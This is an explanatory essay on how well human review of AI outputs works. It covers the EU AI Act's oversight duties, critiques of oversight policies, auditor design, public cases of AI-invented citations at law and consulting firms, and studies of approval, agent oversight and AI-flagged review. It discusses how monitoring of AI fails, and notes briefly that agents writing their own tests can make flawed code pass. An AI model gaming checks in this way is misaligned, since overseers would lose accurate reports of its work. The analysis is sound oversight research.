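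The law so far relies on the less specific kind of claim. The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Drafting safety reports may not be a high-risk use, but sifting job applications is. If the drug company also bought an AI tool to rank applicants, it couldn't avoid the duties by leaving the final choice to a person. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that, in the European Commission's view, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

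The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly sets out how a developer must design the tool. The design must let overseers understand what the tool can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 covers the drug company, as the organisation using the tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the company must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use and inform the authorities if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. Otherwise the company is largely free to organise oversight as it likes.

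Neither article sets a minimum level of competence or requires anyone to measure it. A recruiter who has taken a half-day course and one who has found 40 of 50 planted errors might both qualify. Laux noted that the draft Act did not specify qualifications or certificates for overseers. He thought that inferring a duty to test overseers would read too much into the draft, and proposed that technical standards require companies to disclose how well their overseers perform.

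Those standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the delay as one reason why compliance has been more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that they are not binding and that further guidelines on the high-risk requirements will follow.

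The duties themselves are also late. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | New application date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
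| Systems built into products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Article 26's sentence about competence is unchanged in the amended text, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. But lawmakers weakened a more general duty in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now must take measures to support its development. So in late 2026, the Act requires the drug company to support its recruiters' AI literacy, but does not yet require it to give them the competence, training and authority to oversee the tool.

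### Two people for one match

Article 14 requires a second reviewer in only one case. When a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition at a distance, identifies someone, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because a wrong match has serious consequences, and one of the two people may be the system's operator.

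Both people examine the match itself, so this is re-reading at level one. Laux doubts that requiring two people makes the decision more competent. He argues that two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, and that a rule meant to improve competence should add a third. He suggests that the rule makes more sense as protection against people with bad motives.

His objection is stronger against majority voting than against a rule that gives each verifier a veto. Suppose each verifier confirms 10% of false matches and 95% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent.

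| Who must confirm | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 95% |
| Both of two people | 1% | 90% |
| Any two of three people | 3% | 99% |

Three people lose fewer true matches, but two people who can each veto a match let through fewer false ones, which the rule exists to prevent. The larger problem is that the two checks may not be independent. Article 14 requires them to be done "separately" but doesn't bar the second person from knowing what the first concluded, and both people know that the system has found a match. If one person alone would confirm 10% of false matches, and the second goes along with 80% of those mistakes, together they will still confirm 8%. The FBI's examiners in the Mayfield case also checked the fingerprint one after another.

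The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Some critics think that rules like these can do more harm than having no oversight rule. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can adopt a bad tool on the grounds that a person will supervise it, and the agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for the harm the tool does.

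Walter (2023) makes a similar argument about the draft AI Act in a policy brief. He concludes that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that their monitoring prevents harm in that particular case. He cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. He overstates his case when he says the Act gives no consideration to human error, since the draft already mentioned automation bias. But the draft asked overseers to remain aware of that bias, and in the cockpit experiments, reminding people to verify an automated aid made no difference.

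Lawmakers are still writing such rules. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that having a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for government AI.

In the experiments described earlier, people often caught between a third and a half of the errors, so Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people catch nothing. But his second claim can hold even when the overseer catches many errors. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office get 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. An algorithm gets 100 wrong, and an overseer corrects 40 of those, leaving 60. If the office adopted the algorithm only because it could promise an overseer, the promise has left claimants worse off. If the caseworkers had been getting 80 wrong, the same algorithm and overseer would have been an improvement. The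 strength of the objection therefore depends on how accurate the old process was and what the office would have done without the promise of oversight.

EU data protection law restricts automated decisions only when they are made "solely" by machine. Laux describes the worry that an organisation could escape this restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Data protection authorities have responded that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. Avoiding regulation this way is harder under the AI Act, because adding a person doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class.

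Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. If there was no evidence, it would have to run experiments. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This adds a level of review by the public, who mostly lack the expertise to judge the experiments, though they may be good judges of whether they want the algorithm at all.

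### Laux's answer, and where the two part

Laux accepts much of this, including that overseers are fallible, that the remedy is institutional design, and that there are good reasons to test oversight before relying on it. His own proposal starts from the idea in democratic theory that democracies have elections, courts and separated powers because people don't fully trust officials, and that these arrangements can make it reasonable to trust them more. He applies this idea to the people who oversee AI and derives six principles. The table shows what he expects each principle to do.

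| Principle | What it could mean in practice | Effect on overseers' competence | Effect on their incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show that the oversight works | Better | Better |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate the auditors | Possibly worse | Better |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide | Perhaps better | Better |
| Limited powers | Have oversight bodies check each other | Perhaps better | Better |
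| Accountability | Allow appeals and liability claims | Better | Better |
| Transparency | Publish how the oversight works and performs | Better | Better |

Nobody has tested these expectations as a set. Laux himself is more confident about incentives than about competence, because rotating auditors have less time to learn a system, and groups can amplify their members' mistakes.

Laux and Green disagree about what should happen when there is no good evidence that oversight works. Under Green's proposal, the agency may not use the algorithm until it has such evidence. Laux is more willing to use fallible overseers and add checks on their work. He thinks no general verdict on their reliability is available, and that some of what they protect is hard to measure. An agency can count deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a report claiming to prove that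 overseers keep decisions fair could create an illusion of certainty. Laux also values human control for its own sake and doesn't want poor test results to become an argument for abolishing it.

Green has the better answer for errors like the one in the safety report. The statistician has good motives but doesn't think of the dropouts, so appeals and rotation would do little before the report goes out. Justification, which Laux takes largely from Green, is the principle most likely to help. Laux's other principles matter more when a reviewer has a reason to ignore errors. A test with planted errors might not identify such a reviewer, because someone who knows about the test can behave well until it ends.

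### Whether competence lasts

A reviewer who passes a test this year may not pass it in five years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that people keep their competence through practice, and that AI systems are now doing the work that used to provide that practice. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become less able to sense what a contract has left out.

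This is plausible, but the lawyer is hypothetical, and the piece reports no measurements of anyone's skill before and after. The error rates of around 55% that it cites come from flight-simulator studies of automation bias, and neglecting to check is different from losing the ability to check.

In Carrasco's experiment, accounting students found more mechanical errors after preparing some audit work themselves. This comes closer to measuring the effect, but it doesn't show how quickly an experienced statistician would get worse at reviewing if she stopped doing the work.

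The drug company could measure the loss itself by testing the statistician before the drafting system arrived and again every year, using new material of the same difficulty. It would also need to test some colleagues who still wrote their own drafts, in case everyone's scores changed for another reason. Each test would need about 80 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of errors she catches, and about 290 for a fall from 80% to 70%. If the company planted only ten errors a year, it would usually miss even the larger fall.

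The World Economic Forum piece recommends that overseers regularly practise without the AI system, as pilots have to fly without autopilot. The statistician, for example, could draft one report in ten herself. The piece also proposes asking whether an overseer could still do the job without the AI. That question is useful for routine work but a poor standard for the hardest tasks. On a set of doctoral-level science questions the piece cites, human experts get about 65% right and the leading model about 94%. An expert who can't match the model may still catch some of its errors, and someone who writes excellent reports may review other people's carelessly, so the company has to test reviewing as well as drafting.

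### Outside auditors as a further level

Companies that develop AI systems also have their own review chains. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign four responsibilities under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. An outside auditor adds another level of review, but usually knows less about the system than anyone inside the company.

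An auditor doesn't need the same knowledge as the people under review. In Laux's example, the auditor of a hospital's AI system may need advanced statistics to detect biased treatment recommendations, but not a full medical education. Such an auditor could find a pattern across thousands of patients that no doctor would notice, but would be little help in deciding whether one patient got the right treatment.

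Auditors may also be lenient if developers choose them, because they may want to be hired again. Laux suggests rotating auditors while requiring a minimum level of competence. He also thinks competition between oversight providers could work well, but this is hard to reconcile with his worry about leniency, because developers might prefer the most lenient provider. Competition would be more likely to help if auditors had to publish how many planted faults they had found, or if someone other than the developer chose them.

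In the United States, Illinois lawmakers have pursued audit requirements, and California lawmakers have pursued a registry of auditors. A requirement can make sure that an audit takes place, while a registry helps a developer or regulator find an auditor and may make it easier to hold that auditor to account. Neither is evidence by itself that an auditor is competent. Being listed on a registry is only a claim of competence unless the auditor had to pass a test to be listed.

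The public also needs to know what the auditors saw. Suppose two auditors examine the drug company's drafting system and both report finding no serious errors. The first read 20 drafts that the developer picked, while the second read 352 drawn at random. If the second auditor would have recognised any serious error, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the system's drafts contain one. The first auditor's 20 drafts would have ruled out only error rates above about 14% even if they had been drawn at random, and because the developer picked them, they rule out very little.

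A published audit should state which version of the system the auditors examined, who chose the material, whether they could run their own tests, and what the developer withheld. It should also say whether the developer could change the text before publication. Laux would also include any use of AI in the audit, along with the methods and data behind it. Before trusting an audit that found no errors, a reader would want to know if the auditors had used a copy of the drafting system to check its own drafts.

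## How layered human review of AI outputs has performed

Organisations that don't test their reviewers often learn from outsiders what those reviewers missed. Since 2025 this has happened to several prominent firms that published or filed documents containing errors apparently made by AI tools. These cases don't show how often review fails.

### Invented references at respected firms

In April 2026, the American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion containing AI "hallucinations", such as citations of court cases that a model had made up. In its letter to the judge, the firm described the safeguards that should have caught them (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Before lawyers could use AI tools, they had to complete two training modules, which included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Firm policy required anyone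 who used the tools to check each citation independently. The firm also had a procedure for reviewing legal citations, whether or not they came from AI.

The Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers who prepared the motion didn't follow the firm's AI policy, so they probably never checked the AI's citations. That left only the general citation review, which missed the invented citations and some errors that people had apparently made. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes the miss as a failure to review the citations properly. It isn't clear whether anyone looked up the cases, or how many people read the motion before the firm filed it.

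The firm then rechecked everything it had filed in the case. It corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion and another 21 across five other documents. It believes people made the errors in those five documents. Many of the corrections are small, such as fixing a wrong page number. But they show that the firm's reviewers had also been missing ordinary human mistakes, so the failure wasn't entirely due to how convincing AI-written text is.

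Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors in the motion. Lawyers for other parties make good reviewers because they often gain from finding a mistake, but they may have the same weaknesses as the lawyers whose work they check. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* mentions a Mississippi case that a judge had to pause after it emerged that lawyers on both sides had used AI to prepare their filings.

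In June 2026, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI agents that it had published the previous October. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, concluded in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. City AM reported in *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* that the other 40 had fake titles. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* gives a more careful breakdown, in which 28 citations altered the title or other details of a real source and 12 were too vague to check.

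GPTZero sells a tool for finding such errors, so it benefits from publicising them. But People Matters' *KPMG withdraws AI report after UBS, NHS and Swiss Railways dispute claims* reports that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Railways and Transport for London also called KPMG's statements about their use of AI untrue or misleading. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that KPMG described Emirates' Sara as a chatbot that could change passengers' flights, when Sara is a robot assistant that can't do this.

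KPMG said that it expects its staff to follow its AI guidelines, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", but its statement did not name anyone responsible for that oversight. GPTZero's investigator suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations, which would mean that the review never happened, rather than that reviewers missed the errors. KPMG had not explained how the errors got in, so even AI's role is inferred from the kind of errors.

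City AM reports that Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government in October 2025 because the use of AI had caused several errors in a report Deloitte wrote for it. The refund shows that the errors reached the client, but not who at Deloitte should have caught them or whether officials checked the report before accepting it.

Peer review at academic conferences is a clearer case, because we know that several people read each paper. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found hundreds of invented or altered citations in at least 53 papers published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Some citations combined the titles and authors of several real papers, while others were wrong only in a detail, such as a guessed first name. Three or more reviewers had read each paper, so at least 159 reviews failed to keep these citations out. The reviewers worked in parallel at level one, and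 each may have assumed that someone else would check the references or that checking them wasn't part of the job. GPTZero itself claims that its tool is more than 99% accurate.

Checking a reference usually takes a few minutes and little expertise, so these cases are weak evidence about whether reviewers can assess work outside their specialty. They are better evidence that people skip checks they could do, either because nobody has clearly assigned them the job or because they trust that someone else has done it.

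Invented references are also the kind of error most likely to become public. Anyone can look up a cited court case and show that it doesn't exist. If the drug company's board approved a safety report with the dropout error in it, no outsider could see the mistake without the trial data. So we shouldn't infer that invented references are the main error reviewers miss.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

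*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission discussion site, calls the Sullivan & Cromwell case "conclusive". It argues that if such careful lawyers can't catch AI errors, no review process that relies on people can. One failure shows that reviewers at a good firm can miss errors, but it doesn't show that they never catch any.

Public cases of legal filings with invented citations don't show how often reviewers catch them, because firms have no reason to announce the citations they removed before filing. Ten public cases in a year could mean that reviewers stopped half of 20 such drafts or 99% of 1,000. Some of the filings that got through may also never be discovered.

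The same problem affects the conference papers, because GPTZero's count leaves out any invented references that reviewers caught.

### Social-science papers with and without human approval

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had an AI system carry out 280 social-science studies, from choosing a research question to drafting the paper. Three experts then judged by majority vote whether each study was feasible with the available data, whether its method could support a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results.

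In 100 of the 200 runs in the main experiment, AI agents did everything, including writing new code for each study to prepare the data and run the statistics. In the other 100, a person had to approve the research question, the method and publication, and fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics. The failure rate was 72% in the fully automated runs and 16% in the others.

Zhu and colleagues had also changed how the system did its calculations, so that difference isn't the effect of human approval alone. To separate the effects of the two changes, they did 80 more runs, 20 for each combination.

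| How the system did the calculations | Failures without human approval | Failures with human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by the language model | 70% (14 of 20) | 45% (9 of 20) |
| Fixed code | 35% (7 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) |

Runs with human approval failed less often in both rows, but the samples are small. Across both rows, 21 of 40 runs failed without approval and 13 of 40 failed with it, a drop of 20 percentage points (95% interval about −1 to 41). Approval may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. Zhu and colleagues also attached AI approval agents to the human decision points, and the main experiment's runs without human approval lacked these agents too, so part of any benefit may come from the extra AI check.

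The definition of failure matters even more. Zhu and colleagues counted a person's refusal to approve a flawed study as a success, because the study didn't go forward. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad papers out of print. But someone who refused every study would have a failure rate of zero, and the AI system working alone had nobody who could lower its rate by refusing.

In the main experiment, the experts found the method unconvincing in 69% of the runs without the changes and 35% of the runs with them. The redesign roughly halved the share of studies with weak methods, a smaller improvement than the fall from 72% to 16% suggests. At least 19 of the 35 runs with weak methods didn't count as failures, presumably because someone refused to approve them.

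If that is right, people stopped at least 19 of at least 35 flawed studies, or 54%, which is close to what auditors achieve with planted errors. They would also have approved at most 81 studies, of which 16, or about one in five, had a critical defect. The experts' judgements may not have been fully blind, because a recorded refusal would have revealed which design had produced a study.

One of the refused studies was meant to estimate how a rural health-insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation, by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. The question passed the first human approval, but fixed code then tested the trends and found that they differed sharply. Early drafts understated the problem, later rounds of AI review made it explicit, and the person at the end refused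 to approve the paper. A test that the language model couldn't rewrite had already exposed the flaw, so the approver didn't have to discover it. A drug company could do something similar by having fixed code count the dropouts in every trial and print the totals on the board's summary page.

Zhu and colleagues expected their design to help most when the language model knew little about the data. The failure rate fell from 88% to 16% on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, and from 64% to 20% on a modern survey of older adults. The larger drop on the registers fits their prediction, but each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the fixed code may have made more difference than the people did.

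They also propose a formula for how a supervisor should divide her effort between approving particular steps and overseeing the project in general. The best share for approvals is

λ = (1/a) × ln(χ × n × a / z)

where n is the number of versions the system produces of each step, χ is higher when those versions are more alike in quality, and a and z are how productive her effort is in approvals and in general oversight. With χ = 2, a = 3 and z = 2, she should spend 60% of her effort on approvals if there are two versions and 90% if there are five. If the formula gives zero or less, she shouldn't approve individual steps at all. The formula rests on an assumption that each extra version makes coordination harder and that approvals reduce this burden. The experiment didn't test it, since nobody varied how the supervisor divided her effort.

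### How developers oversee software agents

AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Software developers who use them have more freedom to choose when to review the work than approvers in an experiment, who have to stop and decide at fixed points. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers about how they oversee agents.

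The developers described four kinds of oversight. They configured what an agent could do before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it carry out the plan, and reviewed the code afterwards. Most discussions of human review cover only the last of these, but an error can be much easier to see in a plan. If the drug company's system had to list its methods before it wrote anything, one line might read "count patients without a final visit as uninjured". The statistician would be more likely to notice the problem there than in a table on page 61 of a finished report. Reviewing the plan wouldn't help if it left that line out.

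Developers struggled to review the code that agents wrote, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That is sensible when mistakes are easy to fix. But a test only covers what its author thought of, and if an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

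The participants were experienced, and 13 of them had been programming for at least seven years. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Less experienced developers would probably find the work harder. We can't tell from the interviews how many errors anyone caught.

A company that looks for the answer in its ordinary records can easily misread them. Suppose its developers submit 100 changes a month before they start using agents. Reviewers accept 80, and the company later reverses four of those because they cause problems. With agents, the developers submit 200 changes a month, reviewers accept 160, and the company reverses eight. The acceptance rate is still 80%, and the company still reverses 5% of accepted changes. The agents' code may be as good as the old code, and reviewers may be checking it as carefully as before. But reviewers who have stopped reading closely could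 also accept 80% of changes out of habit, and the company can reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault.

The reversal rate also leaves out faults that developers fix with a later change and faults that won't cause trouble until next year. The company could learn more from how much time reviewers spend. If their total hours haven't increased, they now spend half as long on each change. They might have better tools, though, so the company would still need to plant errors or recheck a random sample of accepted changes to find out whether review has become worse. Even if reviewers are as good as before, twice as many faults now reach customers because there are twice as many changes.

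### When reviewers can see what an AI has flagged

Some companies have AI systems check each output first and show the human reviewer what they find. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied this approach at their own company, which generates 15-second video advertisements from product listings. AI judges flagged possible problems in each scene, such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place. Human reviewers had to accept or reject each finding and could add problems the AI had missed.

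Agarwaal and colleagues compared reviews of 60 advertisements made with the findings visible with later reviews made with them hidden. Seeing the findings made a large difference to how often reviewers said a scene showed the product incorrectly.

| Reviews compared | Scenes marked wrong, findings visible | Scenes marked wrong, findings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 advertisements | 58% | 26% |
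| The 39 that three people reviewed with findings visible | 61% | 29% |
| One reviewer who saw all 60 both ways | 57% | 19% |

In the top two rows, the visible figures are majority verdicts and the hidden figures are averages of two reviewers. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because the results of the reviewer who saw the advertisements both ways changed just as much. That reviewer did the hidden round two weeks after the visible one, and any memory of the findings should have made the two sets of results more alike.

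Nobody had independently labelled these scenes, so Agarwaal and colleagues can't say which of the extra marks were correct. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers missed half the defects when working without the AI or were giving in to its suggestions.

In a separate test on 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing any AI findings, the product judge caught 26 of the 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of the 91 sound ones. In the review round, which covered 120 advertisements, it flagged 70% of scenes. If it was as accurate there as in the test, about 65% of all scenes in the round were defective and 84% of its flags were right. Reviewers accepted 75% of its findings, so on that assumption they were not too trusting overall, and the people who worked without the findings missed many defects.

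But this estimate depends heavily on the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flagged half of the scenes without defects, rather than a third, then only about 50% of scenes were defective and 65% of its flags were right, so reviewers would have accepted some false findings. The test may well have overstated the judge's accuracy, because Agarwaal and colleagues left out 26 scenes that the labellers disagreed on, and these were probably the hardest.

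Reviewers rejected 153 of the AI's 187 findings about mispronounced words, perhaps because anyone can replay a word and hear whether it sounds right. Comparing a moving suitcase with a set of catalogue photos takes more work, so a confidently worded finding may influence reviewers most in that kind of check.

Showing the findings may also have kept reviewers attentive. When the findings were hidden, the reviewer who saw everything twice marked 25% of scenes as wrong in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, while the typical time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. When they were visible, the share was about 60% at both the start and the end. The software wouldn't accept a review until the person had responded to every finding, which makes it harder to lose focus. These figures come from only one person, who had already seen the advertisements once before the hidden round.

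Hiding earlier conclusions from reviewers, as in blind review, deprives them of help when those conclusions are useful. A company could get some of the benefits of both blind review and access to the AI's findings by having reviewers record their own marks before they see the findings.

### Which outputs reach a person

The reviewers of the advertisements answered every question about every one. Many organisations can't afford that, so they send people only the outputs that seem doubtful, which can miss problems that people would mark. In Agarwaal and colleagues' data, reviewers marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and in 60 of those the AI judge for scripts had found nothing. If the company had asked people about the script only when the judge flagged it, it would have missed the problems marked in those 60 reviews, about two-thirds of the total.

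The share of errors that review catches equals the share that reaches reviewers times the share of those that they detect. If half of all errors reach the statistician and she finds half of those, the company catches 25%. Even if she found every error that reached her, the company would still miss half.

*Beyond accuracy* shows that small changes in a model's setup can greatly change how many answers a routing rule sends to human reviewers. The language model GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight slightly different setups. Each setup matched human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions. A rule sending every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the setup.

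If we count every disagreement with the human coders as an error, we can estimate how many of the errors a person would have seen. The table includes another rule, which sends a question to a person whenever the eight setups don't all give the same answer.

| Rule for sending answers to a person | Share of answers sent | Share of errors sent |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, default setup | 36.0% | About 65% |
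| Low score, model reasons before answering | 0.9% | About 2% |
| Any disagreement among the eight setups | 24.3% | About 48% of the default setup's errors |

With the default setup, the rule did much better than picking answers at random, since a random 36% of answers would contain about 36% of the errors. When the model reasoned before answering, the same rule was almost useless, probably because the software took the score from a point in the model's output that could come before the model had settled on an answer. A manager who saw that only 0.9% of answers needed review might think the system had become very reliable, though its accuracy had barely changed.

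Disagreement among the setups works better than that, but it can't reveal errors they all share. On 191 questions, all eight setups chose the same topic and the human coders chose a different one. Some of these may not be errors, because a question can fit more than one topic. For example, the coders filed a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble under law and crime, while three of the setups chose social welfare.

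A company can cheaply test its rule for choosing which answers get human review by having a person check a random sample of the answers the rule would leave unreviewed.

### Comparing one human level with two

None of these studies compares one level of human review with two. The advertisement and conference reviewers worked in parallel, and the approvals in the social-science experiment came at different stages of a study, but nobody reviewed the approver. The drug company therefore can't learn from these studies whether its department head catches anything that the statistician missed.

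The company could find out by giving reviewers AI-written reports with planted errors under three arrangements. In the first, a statistician reviews a report for an hour. In the second, she does the same, and the head then spends an hour on her review. In the third, she reviews the report alone for two hours. Without the third arrangement, the company couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the head's own contribution or just from the extra hour of work.

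If one level catches 50% of the errors and two levels catch 64%, as in the earlier example where some errors are invisible to everyone, the company would need about 195 planted errors under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it used only a few reviewers, because one unusually good statistician could then skew the result. Half of the heads should receive only the statistician's notes, and the other half should receive both the notes and the report.
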